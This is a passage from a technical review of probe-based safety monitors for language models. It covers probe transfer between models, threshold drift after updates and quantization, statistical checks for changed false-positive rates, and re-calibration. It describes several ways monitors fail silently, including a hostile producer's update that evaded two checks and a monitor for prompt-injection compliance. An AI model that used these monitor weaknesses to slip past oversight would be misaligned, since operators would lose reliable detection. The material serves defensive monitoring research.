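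Angles are useful here because they stay the same when all of a model's activations are rotated, so an anchored probe would still work on the rotated copy that Elhage and colleagues describe. Multiplying every activation by the same positive number also preserves the angles, but adding the same vector to every activation does not. However, two independently trained models aren't exact rotations of each other, so only an experiment can show whether they place the same prompts at similar angles.

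### How well transferred probes rank

Bakker and Louizos used six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: two Llama, three Qwen and one Mistral. For the safety task, they took 1,000 prompts each from BeaverTails, a curated safety dataset, and Toxic-chat, a collection of real conversations. Each model wrote its own responses, and Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to classify unsafe content, labelled them. The probes learned to predict Llama Guard's labels from the activations. The probes were trained on 600 responses per dataset and tested on another 200.

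Each model served in turn as the target, with the other five as sources. The fourth column of the table averages all five source probes. For the last column, Bakker and Louizos chose the source probe that ranked best on the other four source models. They call this calibration, but it selects a probe and doesn't set a threshold. Neither column uses target labels to fit or choose the probe.

| Task | Ordinary probe, own model | Anchored probe, own model | Transferred, average source | Transferred, chosen source |
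|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe responses, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| Correct answer, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Correct solution, MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and the MMLU questions here test general knowledge. The MATH-500 probes used a separate pool of four models and predicted from the first 128 tokens whether a solution would be correct.

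Switching to angles lowers a probe's performance only slightly on a model's own data, and anchored probes did better on MMLU and MATH-500. The losses come from transferring the probe to another model. Bakker and Louizos report that transfer preserves at least 85% of the AUROC above chance, but for safety that figure is the average of two datasets, 81% on BeaverTails and 90% on Toxic-chat.

The BeaverTails result is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.046 over three runs. Depending on the model, only 2% to 12% of the responses were unsafe, or roughly 4 to 24 of the 200 in a test set.

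On TruthfulQA, most of the performance lost in transfer came from one target model, Llama-3.2-3B. Probes trained on the other models had an average AUROC of 0.464 on this model, although a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself worked well. Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate model on the task, answering 55.8% of two-option questions correctly. Across all the multiple-choice tests, probes transferred better to models that answered more accurately.

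Transfer between model sizes was similarly asymmetric on a larger set of MMLU questions. A probe from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.948 on the 70-billion model, close to the 0.960 of that model's own probe, but transfer from the larger model to the smaller one gave only 0.505. An operator might therefore develop a probe on a small model and use it on a large one. Safety probes may not follow the same pattern, however, because a model can recognise a harmful request without knowing the answers to knowledge questions like those in MMLU.

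### How many unsafe responses they catch

AUROC makes the loss look smaller than it would be in use. Bakker and Louizos also report the TPR at a 10% FPR.

| Dataset | Ordinary probe, own model | Anchored probe, own model | Transferred, average source | Transferred, chosen source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 86.0% | 82.0% | 55.4% | 63.5% |
| Toxic-chat | 68.6% | 65.9% | 47.7% | 53.0% |

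On BeaverTails, the share of unsafe responses missed rises from 18.0% to 36.5% when the anchored probe comes from another model, even with the best available source model. The corresponding detection rate of 63.5% has a standard error of 10.5 points, so the true increase in missed responses could be considerably smaller or larger.

These figures are for a monitor that flags 10% of safe responses. At the 1% FPR that operators usually want, the TPR cannot be higher. Each test set has fewer than 200 safe responses, which is too few to measure the TPR at that FPR well.

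As in Duan's study, the TPR was measured after re-setting the threshold on the new model, so it doesn't measure how the probe would perform if the operator copied T from the source model.

### Models from other families

The six models come from only three families. Bakker and Louizos then applied the chosen probes to three models outside the pool, without using those models' labels to select or adjust anything. For comparison, they trained an anchored probe on each new model.

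| Target | Toxic-chat, own probe | Toxic-chat, transferred | BeaverTails, own probe | BeaverTails, transferred | Unsafe responses, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.896 | 0.876 | 0.951 | 0.792 | 1.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.869 | 0.726 | 0.856 | 0.630 | 4.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.731 | 0.669 | 0.852 | 0.575 | 1.5% |

The Toxic-chat probe transferred to OLMo-3 with almost no loss and much less well to Gemma-3, where the standard error is 0.114. The BeaverTails columns are less informative because only 1.0% to 4.8% of responses are unsafe. A test set of 200 therefore contains about two to ten unsafe responses, and one of the three OLMo-3 runs had none.

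Transfer failed most clearly on GPT-OSS-20B in the mathematics task. The transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.524, while one trained on GPT-OSS reached about 0.785, so the model's activations did contain information about whether a solution would be correct, but the frozen probe didn't capture it. GPT-OSS is the only model in that experiment that sends each token through a selection of specialised subnetworks, which may have contributed. Probes for knowledge questions transferred well to the same model, with an average AUROC of 0.944, so an operator can't assume that a probe will transfer just because another one did.

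Changing the dataset along with the model makes the result worse. Probes trained on BeaverTails had an AUROC of 0.651 when Bakker and Louizos moved them to another model and to Toxic-chat, compared with 0.796 in the reverse direction. Toxic-chat inputs lie further from the BeaverTails anchors than BeaverTails inputs do from the Toxic-chat anchors, which suggests that the anchors should resemble the traffic being monitored. In a variant of the method, mixing anchors from both datasets raised the TPR at a 10% FPR in the weaker direction from 24.9% to 35.5%, but lowered the average AUROC over both directions from 0.750 to 0.704.

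Bakker and Louizos found no reliable way to predict without labels whether a probe will transfer. The similarity between two models' arrangements of the anchors correlated only weakly with transfer success (0.15 to 0.27, depending on the measure). On most of the multiple-choice tasks, 100 anchors worked about as well as 400. However, the anchors must be in the same order for both models. Shuffling all the anchors on the target reduced AUROC on BeaverTails from 0.812 to 0.524.

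### Anchored probes after updates and quantization

Anchors can also help when the architecture stays the same. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on XSTest for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, then fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests, with LoRA or QLoRA on 256 or 512 examples. They also loaded the original models in INT8 and NF4 to measure the effect of quantization alone. Anchored probes that combined six layers retained more of their AUROC than ordinary probes, both after fine-tuning and after quantization. Single-layer anchored probes were less robust, so part of the benefit seems to come from combining layers.

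This result doesn't show that T is also more stable. The test sets have about 75 safe prompts each, which would be too few to measure a 1% FPR.

### Whether one threshold can serve many models

An anchored probe has the same weights on every model, but its threshold T may not carry over. If the target's angles are systematically larger or smaller than the source's, all the scores shift. The formula for $\Delta s$ applies here too, with angles in place of hidden-state entries.

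Indirect evidence suggests that the angles differ in this way. Bakker and Louizos standardise the target's angles with the means and standard deviations from the source. When they replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, many of its scores on the target moved to the extremes, and the average AUROC was 0.577 on BeaverTails and 0.629 on Toxic-chat. Standardising with the target's own anchors raised these values to 0.765 and 0.780. For linear probes, the same change affected AUROC by only about 0.01. This suggests that their ranking is largely unaffected by the choice of statistics, but AUROC doesn't measure whether the threshold T carries over.

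Measuring scores in standard deviations is another way to make models comparable. Messenger's scanner does this, but it grades whole models rather than individual prompts. A model passes if harmful and harmless prompts are separated by more than 3.5 standard deviations. The test covered 14 models, including ordinary instruct models, base models and versions that other developers had modified to stop refusing.

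Messenger checked the pass mark by leaving out one model at a time, recalculating the mark from the other 13 and grading the omitted model. The mark ranged from 2.97 to 4.55, and the grade matched the model's category in 10 of 14 cases (71%). A model with a separation of 4 could therefore pass or fail depending on which other models were used to set the mark.

In two of the four mismatches, the model's behaviour matched the scanner's result. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, for example, is an ordinary instruct model that failed the scan, and it complied with 95% of harmful test requests. The scanner was wrong about the other two models, which passed but complied with 97% and 100% of the requests. Many grades were also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval included 3.5 in 26 of 42 measurements.

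The separation varies with the model and the measurement method. *AASE* reports 7.2 standard deviations for Gemma-2-9B and 4.3 for Gemma-2-2B, and concludes that larger models have better probes. Messenger reports 4.66 for the 9B model and 4.80 for the 2B model, which shows no advantage for the larger model. The two studies used different prompts and methods, so a separation from one can't serve as a benchmark for the other.

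Suppose an operator uses the same threshold T on both Gemma models, and the scores of both classes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The operator sets T halfway between the class means on the larger model, 3.6 above the harmless mean. With the class separations reported in *AASE*, this T catches nearly all harmful prompts on the larger model but only 76% on the smaller one. The FPR is about 0.02% on both, so the operator could not detect the lower catch rate from harmless traffic.

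Even an equal false positive rate depends on harmless scores having the same distribution shape on both models. To express the threshold T in standard deviations, the operator also needs the mean and standard deviation of harmless scores on the target model. With enough of these scores, the operator can set T from them directly.

### What a transferred probe still needs on the target

To deploy a transferred probe, the operator needs both the anchors and scores from harmless inputs on the target, which are used to set T. If the monitor scores responses, those responses must be the target's own answers.

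Measuring the probe's TPR requires labelled harmful examples, because harmless inputs give only the FPR. The mathematics probe on GPT-OSS would have met any FPR target after its threshold was re-set, although it ranked solutions barely better than chance. Harmful examples can be hard to collect when the monitor reads responses. Bakker and Louizos selected prompts that were likely to produce unsafe answers, yet only 1.0% of OLMo-3's responses to the BeaverTails prompts were unsafe. At that rate, finding 100 unsafe responses requires generating about 10,000 responses.

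An operator who has such labels should also try training a new probe on the target. In the six-model experiment, ordinary probes trained on 600 responses, labeled automatically by Llama Guard, caught 86.0% of unsafe BeaverTails responses at a 10% FPR, compared with 63.5% for the transferred probes. Transfer is more attractive when the operator can't label enough data from the target to train a probe, for example because the conversations are private.

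## Checking the threshold after a change

The simplest way to check an old threshold, T, is to run stored harmless prompts through the new build (one served combination of weights, precision, chat template and software) and count how many score at or above T. No single check covers every failure. Other checks need fewer prompts, detect other kinds of damage or help explain why the count changed.

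| Check | Needs | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct count | stored harmless prompts | a changed FPR at T | lost detection |
| Estimated rate | stored harmless prompts | a changed FPR at T, with fewer prompts | lost detection, changes in the shape of the upper tail |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | stored harmless prompts | any large change in the scores | whether the change matters at T |
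| AUROC rule | labelled harmful and harmless prompts | damaged ranking | uniform shifts |
| Similarity of activations (CKA) | any prompts, run through both models | large changes in the activations | shifts common to all prompts |
| Regression of new scores on old | harmful and harmless prompts, scored on both builds | the kind of change | the FPR itself |
| Per-example agreement | any prompts, scored on both builds | changed individual decisions | which build is right |
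| Labelled harmful set | harmful prompts kept secret | lost detection | kinds of harm that the set lacks |

### Counting flags on stored prompts

Suppose 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts reached T on the old build and 25 reach it on the new one. The operator's best estimate is that the FPR has risen from 1% to 2.5%. The reliability of this estimate depends on the number of prompts. For $n$ prompts and a true FPR of $p$, the expected count is $np$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. The table gives both.

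| Prompts | True FPR 0.5% | True FPR 1% | True FPR 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 ± 2.2 | 10 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 4.4 |
| 5,000 | 25 ± 5.0 | 50 ± 7.0 | 100 ± 9.9 |

If the FPR was 1% before the change, an operator who tests 1,000 prompts and treats 15 or more flags as an alarm gets a false alarm in about 8% of samples and misses a doubled FPR in about 10%. With 5,000 prompts and an alarm at 75 flags, both errors occur in fewer than 1% of samples. In a small set, a fall in the FPR is harder to detect than a rise. A halved FPR gives five flags per 1,000 prompts on average, but an unchanged FPR also gives five or fewer in about 7% of samples.

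These error rates apply to freshly drawn prompts. If the operator reuses the prompts that set T, an unchanged build gives the same ten flags again, apart from rounding noise, so any other difference comes from the change. But T still carries the sampling error of those prompts.

Zero flagged prompts also needs an explanation. A working monitor with a 1% FPR will almost always flag at least one of 1,000 harmless prompts, but a monitor that receives invalid activations, as with Gemma-3-4B in fp16, would flag none. When very few prompts are tested, a count of zero is weak evidence. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports a benchmark for web agents with only 23 independent harmless calibration examples, too few to establish even a 10% FPR. A monitor with a true FPR of 10% would flag none of the 23 about 9% of the time.

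The same work warns against counting false alarms in the wrong unit, because a monitor can have many chances to raise one during a single agent task. If a harmless task contains 20 checks, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of such tasks will trigger at least one. An operator who stops the whole task after an alarm should therefore measure the false-alarm rate per task rather than per check.

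Watching the share of live traffic that the monitor flags takes less effort, but Shire and Kim point out that this share also depends on how many prompts are harmful. With an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 75%, a monitor flags 1.07% of traffic when one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and 1.74% when one in 100 is. An operator who sees only the flag rate can't tell this increase from a rise in the FPR.

### Estimating the rate from the mean and spread

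The direct count uses only the few prompts at the top of the list. Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check uses all of the stored prompts. It takes the mean and standard deviation of their scores on the old build ($\mu_0$, $\sigma_0$) and on the new one ($\mu_1$, $\sigma_1$), and compares the shares of two bell curves that lie above T:

$$G = \frac{1-\Phi\!\left(\dfrac{T-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}\right)}{1-\Phi\!\left(\dfrac{T-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}\right)}$$

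The check raises an alarm when $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the earlier example, the mean of the harmless scores rose from 0 to 0.2 and their standard deviation from 1 to 1.1, with T at 2.326. The share of the curve's area above T rose from 1% to 2.66%, so $G$ is about 2.7 and the check raises an alarm.

The estimated-rate check uses only the calibration prompts, and Shire and Kim evaluate it against the FPR on other prompts. The two-moment model instead explains a measured change in FPR using the mean and spread of the same prompts used to measure it.

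If the scores follow a bell curve, an FPR estimated from the mean and standard deviation of 1,000 scores on the new build has a sampling error of about 16% of its value, compared with 31% for a count of ten flags. This advantage should matter most for small calibration sets. Shire and Kim report that with 200 prompts, the estimate separated damaged from undamaged cases better than the count did.

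The drawback of this check is that it assumes the distribution is a bell curve. If the upper tail is heavier than a bell curve's but has the same shape before and after the change, much of the error cancels in the ratio, though less of it cancels after a large downward shift. In Shire and Kim's experiment with fixed shifts, the check flagged 95.1% of the damaged cases but cleared only 56.8% of the undamaged ones. At least four fifths of the false alarms followed downward shifts, and the direct count raised fewer false alarms in those cases. An operator who sees a low $G$ should therefore confirm it with a count, preferably on a larger set.

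### How the checks did on known failures

Shire and Kim tested the checks on the nine base-model tests of their first phase, at every second layer, which gives 156 cells. They counted a cell as damaged if the FPR on separate test prompts at least doubled or at least halved. Averaged over the random splits, 103 cells were damaged and 53 were not.

| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
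|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 47.9% | more than 89.8% |
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |

The direct count and the estimated rate did about equally well. Shire and Kim give no confidence intervals, and the cells come from only nine tests, so the small differences between the two may be due to chance. The count isn't perfect because the calibration and test prompts are different samples, so a cell whose FPR has roughly doubled can fall just above the cut-off on one and just below it on the other.

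When the check used the estimated rate, most of its misses came from updates with modest effects. After the base-to-instruct update of Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged only one of about three damaged layers per split. In the Mistral-7B update on Aegis, it flagged all 16 damaged layers. The check was even more accurate on the fine-tuned models, where it flagged 95.9% of damaged cells and cleared 98.8% of undamaged ones. But when Shire and Kim removed the test prompts that had leaked into the HH-harmless training data, the share of undamaged cells it cleared in the safety runs fell to 78.4%, and they don't know why.

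The **Kolmogorov–Smirnov test** compares the whole distribution of scores before and after the change. For every possible score, it computes the share of prompts at or below that score on each build, then reports the largest difference between the two shares. With 1,000 prompts per build, a difference of about 0.061 is significant at the 5% level. An upward shift of 0.16 standard deviations is enough to produce that difference, although it raises the FPR only from 1% to 1.5%. The test could miss a change that affects only the top of the distribution and raises the FPR from 1% to 2%, because the largest difference could be as small as 0.01.

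The main problem in Shire and Kim's cells was false alarms. If one update in ten damages the threshold and the checks perform as in the table, about half of the alarms from the estimated rate would be correct, compared with about one in five from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. An operator who has to investigate every alarm would probably stop trusting the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced **average thresholded confidence**, a method for predicting a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data. It learns a confidence threshold from labelled data and predicts accuracy as the share of new examples above that threshold. On image and other datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Shire and Kim adapted it to the monitor's operating point,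 where it flagged fewer than half of the damaged cells. But its values ranked damaged cells above undamaged ones slightly better than the estimated rate did (AUROC 0.965 compared with 0.952). A different alarm level might therefore make it competitive, but an operator would need known failures to find that level.

The **AUROC rule** raises an alarm when a probe has a big drop in AUROC or an operational failure by Duan's criteria. It flagged two of the 156 cells. This was largely expected, because AUROC doesn't change when all scores shift together. Across the cells, the correlation between how much an update damaged the ranking and how much it moved the FPR was only 0.37, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.67.

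The rule is still useful for detecting damage to the ranking, which was common in Duan's fine-tuning experiments. An operator with labelled prompts can calculate both AUROC and the direct count from the same run, so there is little reason to use only one.

### Why similar activations are not enough

Some comparisons use neither the probe nor T. A common one is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange the same prompts. Let $X$ hold the old model's activations, with one row per prompt, and $Y$ the new model's. After subtracting each column's mean,

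$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two arrangements are the same up to rotation and overall scale.

In the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer that Shire and Kim tested, yet the FPR rose to 3.2 times its old value. For the Mistral update with the largest rise in FPR, the lowest CKA was 0.918. Many readers would take either CKA value as a sign that little had changed.

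This can happen because CKA's formula subtracts the column means. That removes any movement shared by all prompts, which is the kind that shifts every score. CKA also ignores rotations, but a frozen probe is sensitive to them. It summarises thousands of dimensions, mostly those in which activations vary a lot, while the probe's score depends on a single direction.

No cut-off for CKA would solve this. Khatri found that changes of batch size and number format left CKA at the prompt at 0.995 or higher and altered hardly any verdicts there. Shire and Kim found more than three times as many false alarms at a CKA of 0.993, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and prompts.

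### Finding out what kind of change occurred

If the count has changed, the operator can use Varshney's regression of new scores on old ones to find out why. If the points lie exactly on a rising line, a new threshold T is enough, whereas a slope below 1 with scatter suggests attenuation.

The slope equals the correlation between old and new scores times the ratio of the new standard deviation to the old, so it can fall below 1 even when the spread of the scores is unchanged. For example, if an update only reshuffles the scores and the correlation falls to 0.9, the slope is also 0.9. In Varshney's artificial data, the slope after the milder attenuation was 0.69 and the correlation was 0.97, so the spread had shrunk to about 70% of its old value.

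Varshney also gives the relation between the slope $b$ and the size of the attenuation. If an update multiplies the signal component by $g$, and that component makes up a share $c$ of the variance of the old scores, then

$$b = 1 - c\,(1-g)$$

With $c$ = 0.784 and $g$ = 0.6, the formula gives a slope of 0.686, which matches the experiment. The formula also works for amplification. Multiplying the component by 1.5 gave a slope of 1.39, and AUROC rose from 0.804 to 0.825. For a real update, the operator doesn't know $c$ and so can't work out $g$ from the slope.

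The regression should include harmful prompts. In the worked example of attenuation, a plot of harmless prompts alone would show a perfect diagonal even though the TPR had halved.

Comparing individual decisions shows whether the monitor still flags the same prompts. Khatri recommends reporting how often the decisions agree instead of average accuracy, which hides most of the changed verdicts. For a monitor with a 1% FPR, however, the raw agreement rate is misleading. If the old build flags ten of 1,000 harmless prompts and the new build flags ten different ones, the two still agree on 98% of the prompts.

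Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. In the example, chance agreement is 98.02%, so kappa is about −0.01, which means no agreement beyond chance. In Khatri's experiments, where the classes were much more balanced, kappa was 0.999 at the prompt and 0.941 at the twentieth generated token.

Comparing individual decisions before and after the change also makes the direct count more informative. If 12 of 1,000 benign prompts are newly flagged and two are no longer flagged, the FPR has risen by ten flags per 1,000. If the underlying rate had not changed, the 14 changed decisions should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time.

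### Predicting which monitors to check first

An operator with many monitors and frequent updates may not be able to check them all at once. Duan trained models to predict how much AUROC a probe will lose, using only information available before anyone runs the updated model. The inputs include the kind of update, the monitor's task, the layer, the probe's original error rates, and geometric properties such as the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations.

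Duan compared these predictors with simple lookup tables, which predict the average loss of similar cases. Each test left out one group, such as all results for one kind of update. The scores are Spearman correlations, which measure how well the predicted order matches the actual order. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
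| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One monitoring task | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |

Duan had required a gain of at least 0.05 in two of the four tests. Three tests met this requirement, but the test on an unseen model did not. That test matters most to an operator whose model was not in Duan's experiments. The data covered only two models, so the predictors had to learn from one and predict for the other. The gain for unseen tasks is barely above 0.05, and the comparison may slightly favour the learned predictors, because Duan picked the best of four learning methods with four sets of features but had only eight lookup tables.

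Still, the ranking could save work. If an operator can recheck only 30% of the monitors, the predictor finds up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the lookup table or a random choice. Duan recommends using the predictor to set priorities, not to replace measurement.

This predictor also predicts changes in AUROC, which is the wrong quantity for checking a threshold. None of the 18 main tests in Shire and Kim's study had a big drop in AUROC, so even a perfect version of the predictor would have missed all 11 threshold failures. A similar predictor for the FPR would need data from many updates with frozen thresholds, and so far there are only a few dozen.

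### Testing for missed harmful prompts

A monitor can miss more harmful prompts after an update even if the scores of harmless prompts stay the same. To detect this, the operator needs to run prompts known to be harmful through the new build and count how many the monitor flags at the old threshold T. If the monitor classifies prompts, the operator can reuse labels from before the update, because a request for ransomware is harmful whichever model receives it.

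Because the TPR is much larger than 1%, a small set of harmful prompts is enough to detect a large drop in it. With 100 harmful prompts and a TPR of 75%, the standard deviation of the measured TPR is 4.3 percentage points. The fail-open update of Mistral-7B-Instruct would have been obvious on the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest. Shire and Kim's monitor flagged 47.3% of them before the update and 16.1% after it. The count on harmless prompts would also have revealed this failure, but not how many harmful prompts the monitor now missed.

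Smaller losses are harder to detect, and the choice of prompts can matter as much as their number. After the Qwen release, the TPR fell by 4.6 points on WildGuardMix but rose by 3.1 points on XSTest. After the DPO step of Tulu-3, it fell by 4.7 points on WildGuardMix and rose by 1.1 points on XSTest. An operator who tested only on XSTest would have concluded that detection had improved slightly.

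An average over all harmful prompts can also hide a loss in one category of harm. Shire and Kim therefore kept separate sets of 99, 71 and 47 labelled prompts for three categories and used the largest fall in any set as the alarm signal. The sets were better for detecting a loss than for measuring its size, since the estimated loss was within a factor of 1.5 of the true loss in only five of nine cases.

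Such a labelled set can also catch deliberate tampering. In one of Shire and Kim's experiments, an update from a hostile producer passed both the AUROC rule and the estimated-rate check, but the labelled set flagged it. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because they chose the set after seeing the attack and no attacker tried to evade it. Their prompts also came from public datasets. An operator should keep the set secret, because a producer who knows the prompts could ensure that the monitor still flags them while missing others.

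## Re-setting the threshold: how many harmless prompts, from where, and what it restores

An operator who finds that the old threshold misses its target can usually correct it with the stored harmless prompts and leave the probe alone. The procedure repeats the original calibration on the new build:

1. Run the benign calibration set through the new build, with the same chat template and precision as live traffic, and collect the hidden states at the probe's layer.
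2. Score them with the old probe, including its old means and standard deviations.
3. Sort the scores and read off the new T, for example the tenth-highest of 1,000 for a 1% target.
4. Score a separate set of harmless prompts and count how many reach the new T.

The last step catches gross mistakes, such as reading the wrong layer. It can't confirm the FPR precisely, because both T and the count have sampling error. With 1,000 prompts in each set, the count falls between 3 and 20 in about 95% of cases if the setup is correct. A count of 0 or 60 almost certainly means something went wrong.

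### What the re-set restores

Shire and Kim re-set T in each of the nine tests of their first phase, using 1,000 prompts. The average FPR was 0.98 to 1.02 times its target with stored prompts, and 0.96 to 1.02 times with fresh prompts from the same dataset. The nine tests include the Mistral update that had raised the FPR to 15.1%. Re-setting T also worked for their small neural-network probe, bringing its FPR within a factor of two of the target every time.

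The threshold had not failed open in any of these nine tests. However, Shire and Kim also artificially shifted the scores by up to three standard deviations in either direction, and the range of FPRs after re-setting included the target at every size of shift. Re-setting the threshold should therefore also work when the FPR has fallen.

Once the threshold is re-set for the target FPR, the TPR depends on the new model. In seven of the nine tests, it stayed close to its value before the update or rose above it. In the other two, both of the Mistral update, it fell from 39.6% to 35.1% on Aegis, as mentioned earlier, and from 71.3% to 62.6% on WildGuardMix.

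An operator who re-sets T after this update will see a much larger drop in detection, because the old threshold was catching 79.1% of harmful prompts on Aegis just before the re-set. Most of those extra detections came from a threshold so loose that it also flagged 15 times as many harmless prompts as intended. If the second-stage classifier has spare capacity, the operator could choose a threshold between the old and new ones and accept, say, a 3% FPR.

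Shire and Kim also cite Berlin's method for security detectors. At each release, the method re-sets every possible threshold at once by refitting the whole curve that converts a score into a false positive rate (FPR). The configuration can then store the target FPR instead of a score threshold, and that target keeps its meaning when the scores change.

### How far one re-set can miss

The ratios near 1 are averages over many random splits, but an operator re-sets T once, on one sample, so the true FPR can miss the target. According to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, if T is the $r$-th highest of $m$ independent harmless scores, the true FPR follows a Beta distribution with parameters $r$ and $m-r+1$. For the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, this is Beta(10, 991), with a mean of 1.00% and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. In 95% of cases, the true FPR lies between 0.48%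 and 1.70%.

The chance that the FPR exceeds its target $\alpha$ follows from a simple count. Consider the score that exactly 1% of all harmless prompts exceed. The tenth-highest calibration score lies below it whenever fewer than ten of the 1,000 calibration prompts exceed it. The number that do so follows a binomial distribution, so

$$\Pr(\text{FPR} > \alpha) = \sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{m}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{m-k}$$

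With $r$ = 10, $m$ = 1,000 and $\alpha$ = 1%, an operator who uses the ordinary rule has a 46% chance of ending up above the target.

### Being 95% sure of the rate

To be 95% sure that the FPR is at most 1%, the operator sets the threshold at the $r$-th highest harmless score, using the largest $r$ for which the probability of an FPR above 1% is no more than 5%. With 1,000 prompts, that is the fifth-highest score, for which the probability is 2.9%. For the sixth-highest, it is 6.6%.

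A small set may offer no such score. Even the highest of $m$ scores is too low if none of the $m$ prompts belongs to the top 1%, which happens with probability $0.99^m$. For a general target $\alpha$ and an accepted risk $\delta$, the smallest usable set is

$$m \geq \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\delta$ = 5%, this gives 2,995 prompts for a 0.1% target, 299 for 1%, 59 for 5%, and 29 for 10%. The web-agent benchmark had 23 examples, too few even for the 10% target.

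The guarantee requires a higher T, which misses more harmful prompts. The table shows how this loss shrinks with more harmless prompts at a 1% target. The last column uses the earlier bell-curve example, where a 1% FPR gives a TPR of 75%.

| Prompts | FPR under the ordinary rule (mean ± standard deviation) | Rank for 95% certainty | Average FPR at that rank | TPR at that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
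| 299 | 0.67% ± 0.47 | 1st | 0.33% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% ± 0.31 | 5th | 0.50% | 66% |
| 5,000 | 1.00% ± 0.14 | 39th | 0.78% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 1.00% ± 0.10 | 84th | 0.84% | 73% |

Going from 1,000 to 5,000 prompts recovers most of the lost detections, and the next 5,000 add little.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports the same trade-off for a real probe, which predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request. With 372 independent calibration requests and a 10% target for false alarms, the ordinary threshold caught 81.3% of refusals but flagged 11.4% of the other requests, above the target. The threshold with the 95% guarantee caught 77.8% and flagged 8.7%. About a fifth of the test requests also occur in the training data, which may make both thresholds look better than they are, but it affects them similarly.

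### Repeated prompts, ties and a changed population

The guarantee depends on the number of independent prompts. A file of 100 requests, each in ten wordings, has 1,000 rows but only about 100 independent prompts. That is fewer than the 299 needed, so no score in the file can serve as a threshold that gives 95% certainty of an FPR of at most 1%. When an agent attempts the same task several times, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* keeps only the highest harmless score for each task. The FPR is then the share of tasks with at least one false alarm.

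Ties matter because many prompts can share the score that becomes T. Suppose T is the fifth-highest score among 1,000 prompts, four of which score above 3.5 and another 20 exactly 3.5. T is then 3.5. A monitor that flags scores above T flags four prompts, or 0.4%, while one that flags scores at or above T flags 24, or 2.4%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* uses the strict comparison, under which ties can only lower the FPR. Shire and Kim's rule, described earlier, flags scores equal to T but moves T up when there are too many ties. Either approach is safe if it is used both to choose T and to compare scores with it.

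Low precision makes ties more common. A sigmoid in bf16 rounds to exactly 1 for every raw score above about 6.2, so the highest-scoring prompts can all be tied. Setting T on the raw score avoids this.

The guarantee also assumes that calibration prompts and live prompts come from the same population. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tested a monitor for AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an AI agent uses tools and reads text with hidden malicious instructions. The monitor predicts whether the agent will carry out those instructions. Its threshold came from 100 harmless cases, which gave 95% confidence that the FPR was below 8.9%. On new user tasks, with the same model, it flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%). A count that high would occur only about 0.2% of the time if both sets came from the same population, so the new tasks were enough to break the guarantee.

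### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Which harmless prompts an operator stores can matter more than how many. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) compared two kinds on five models. The first came from XSTest, whose safe prompts use alarming words in harmless ways. The second came from a set of 70 matched pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request about the same topic in similar wording. For example, a request to analyse a malicious program during an authorised investigation shares much of its vocabulary with a request to adapt that program for an attack.

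The probe's direction is the difference between the average activations of harmful and ordinary harmless prompts. Schwarz set the threshold T to catch about 95% of a separate set of 100 harmful prompts and then kept it fixed.

| Model | XSTest safe prompts flagged | Matched harmless prompts flagged | Matched harmful prompts flagged | Average error after re-setting T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 98.6% | 100% | 32.9% |
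| Mistral 7B | 1.2% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0% | 81.4% | 94.3% | 22.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.4% | 97.1% | 100% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.0% | 68.6% | 94.3% | 22.9% |

On the matched prompts, these monitors flag most of the legitimate requests as well as the harmful ones. An operator who tested them on XSTest instead would have concluded that they met or nearly met a 1% target.

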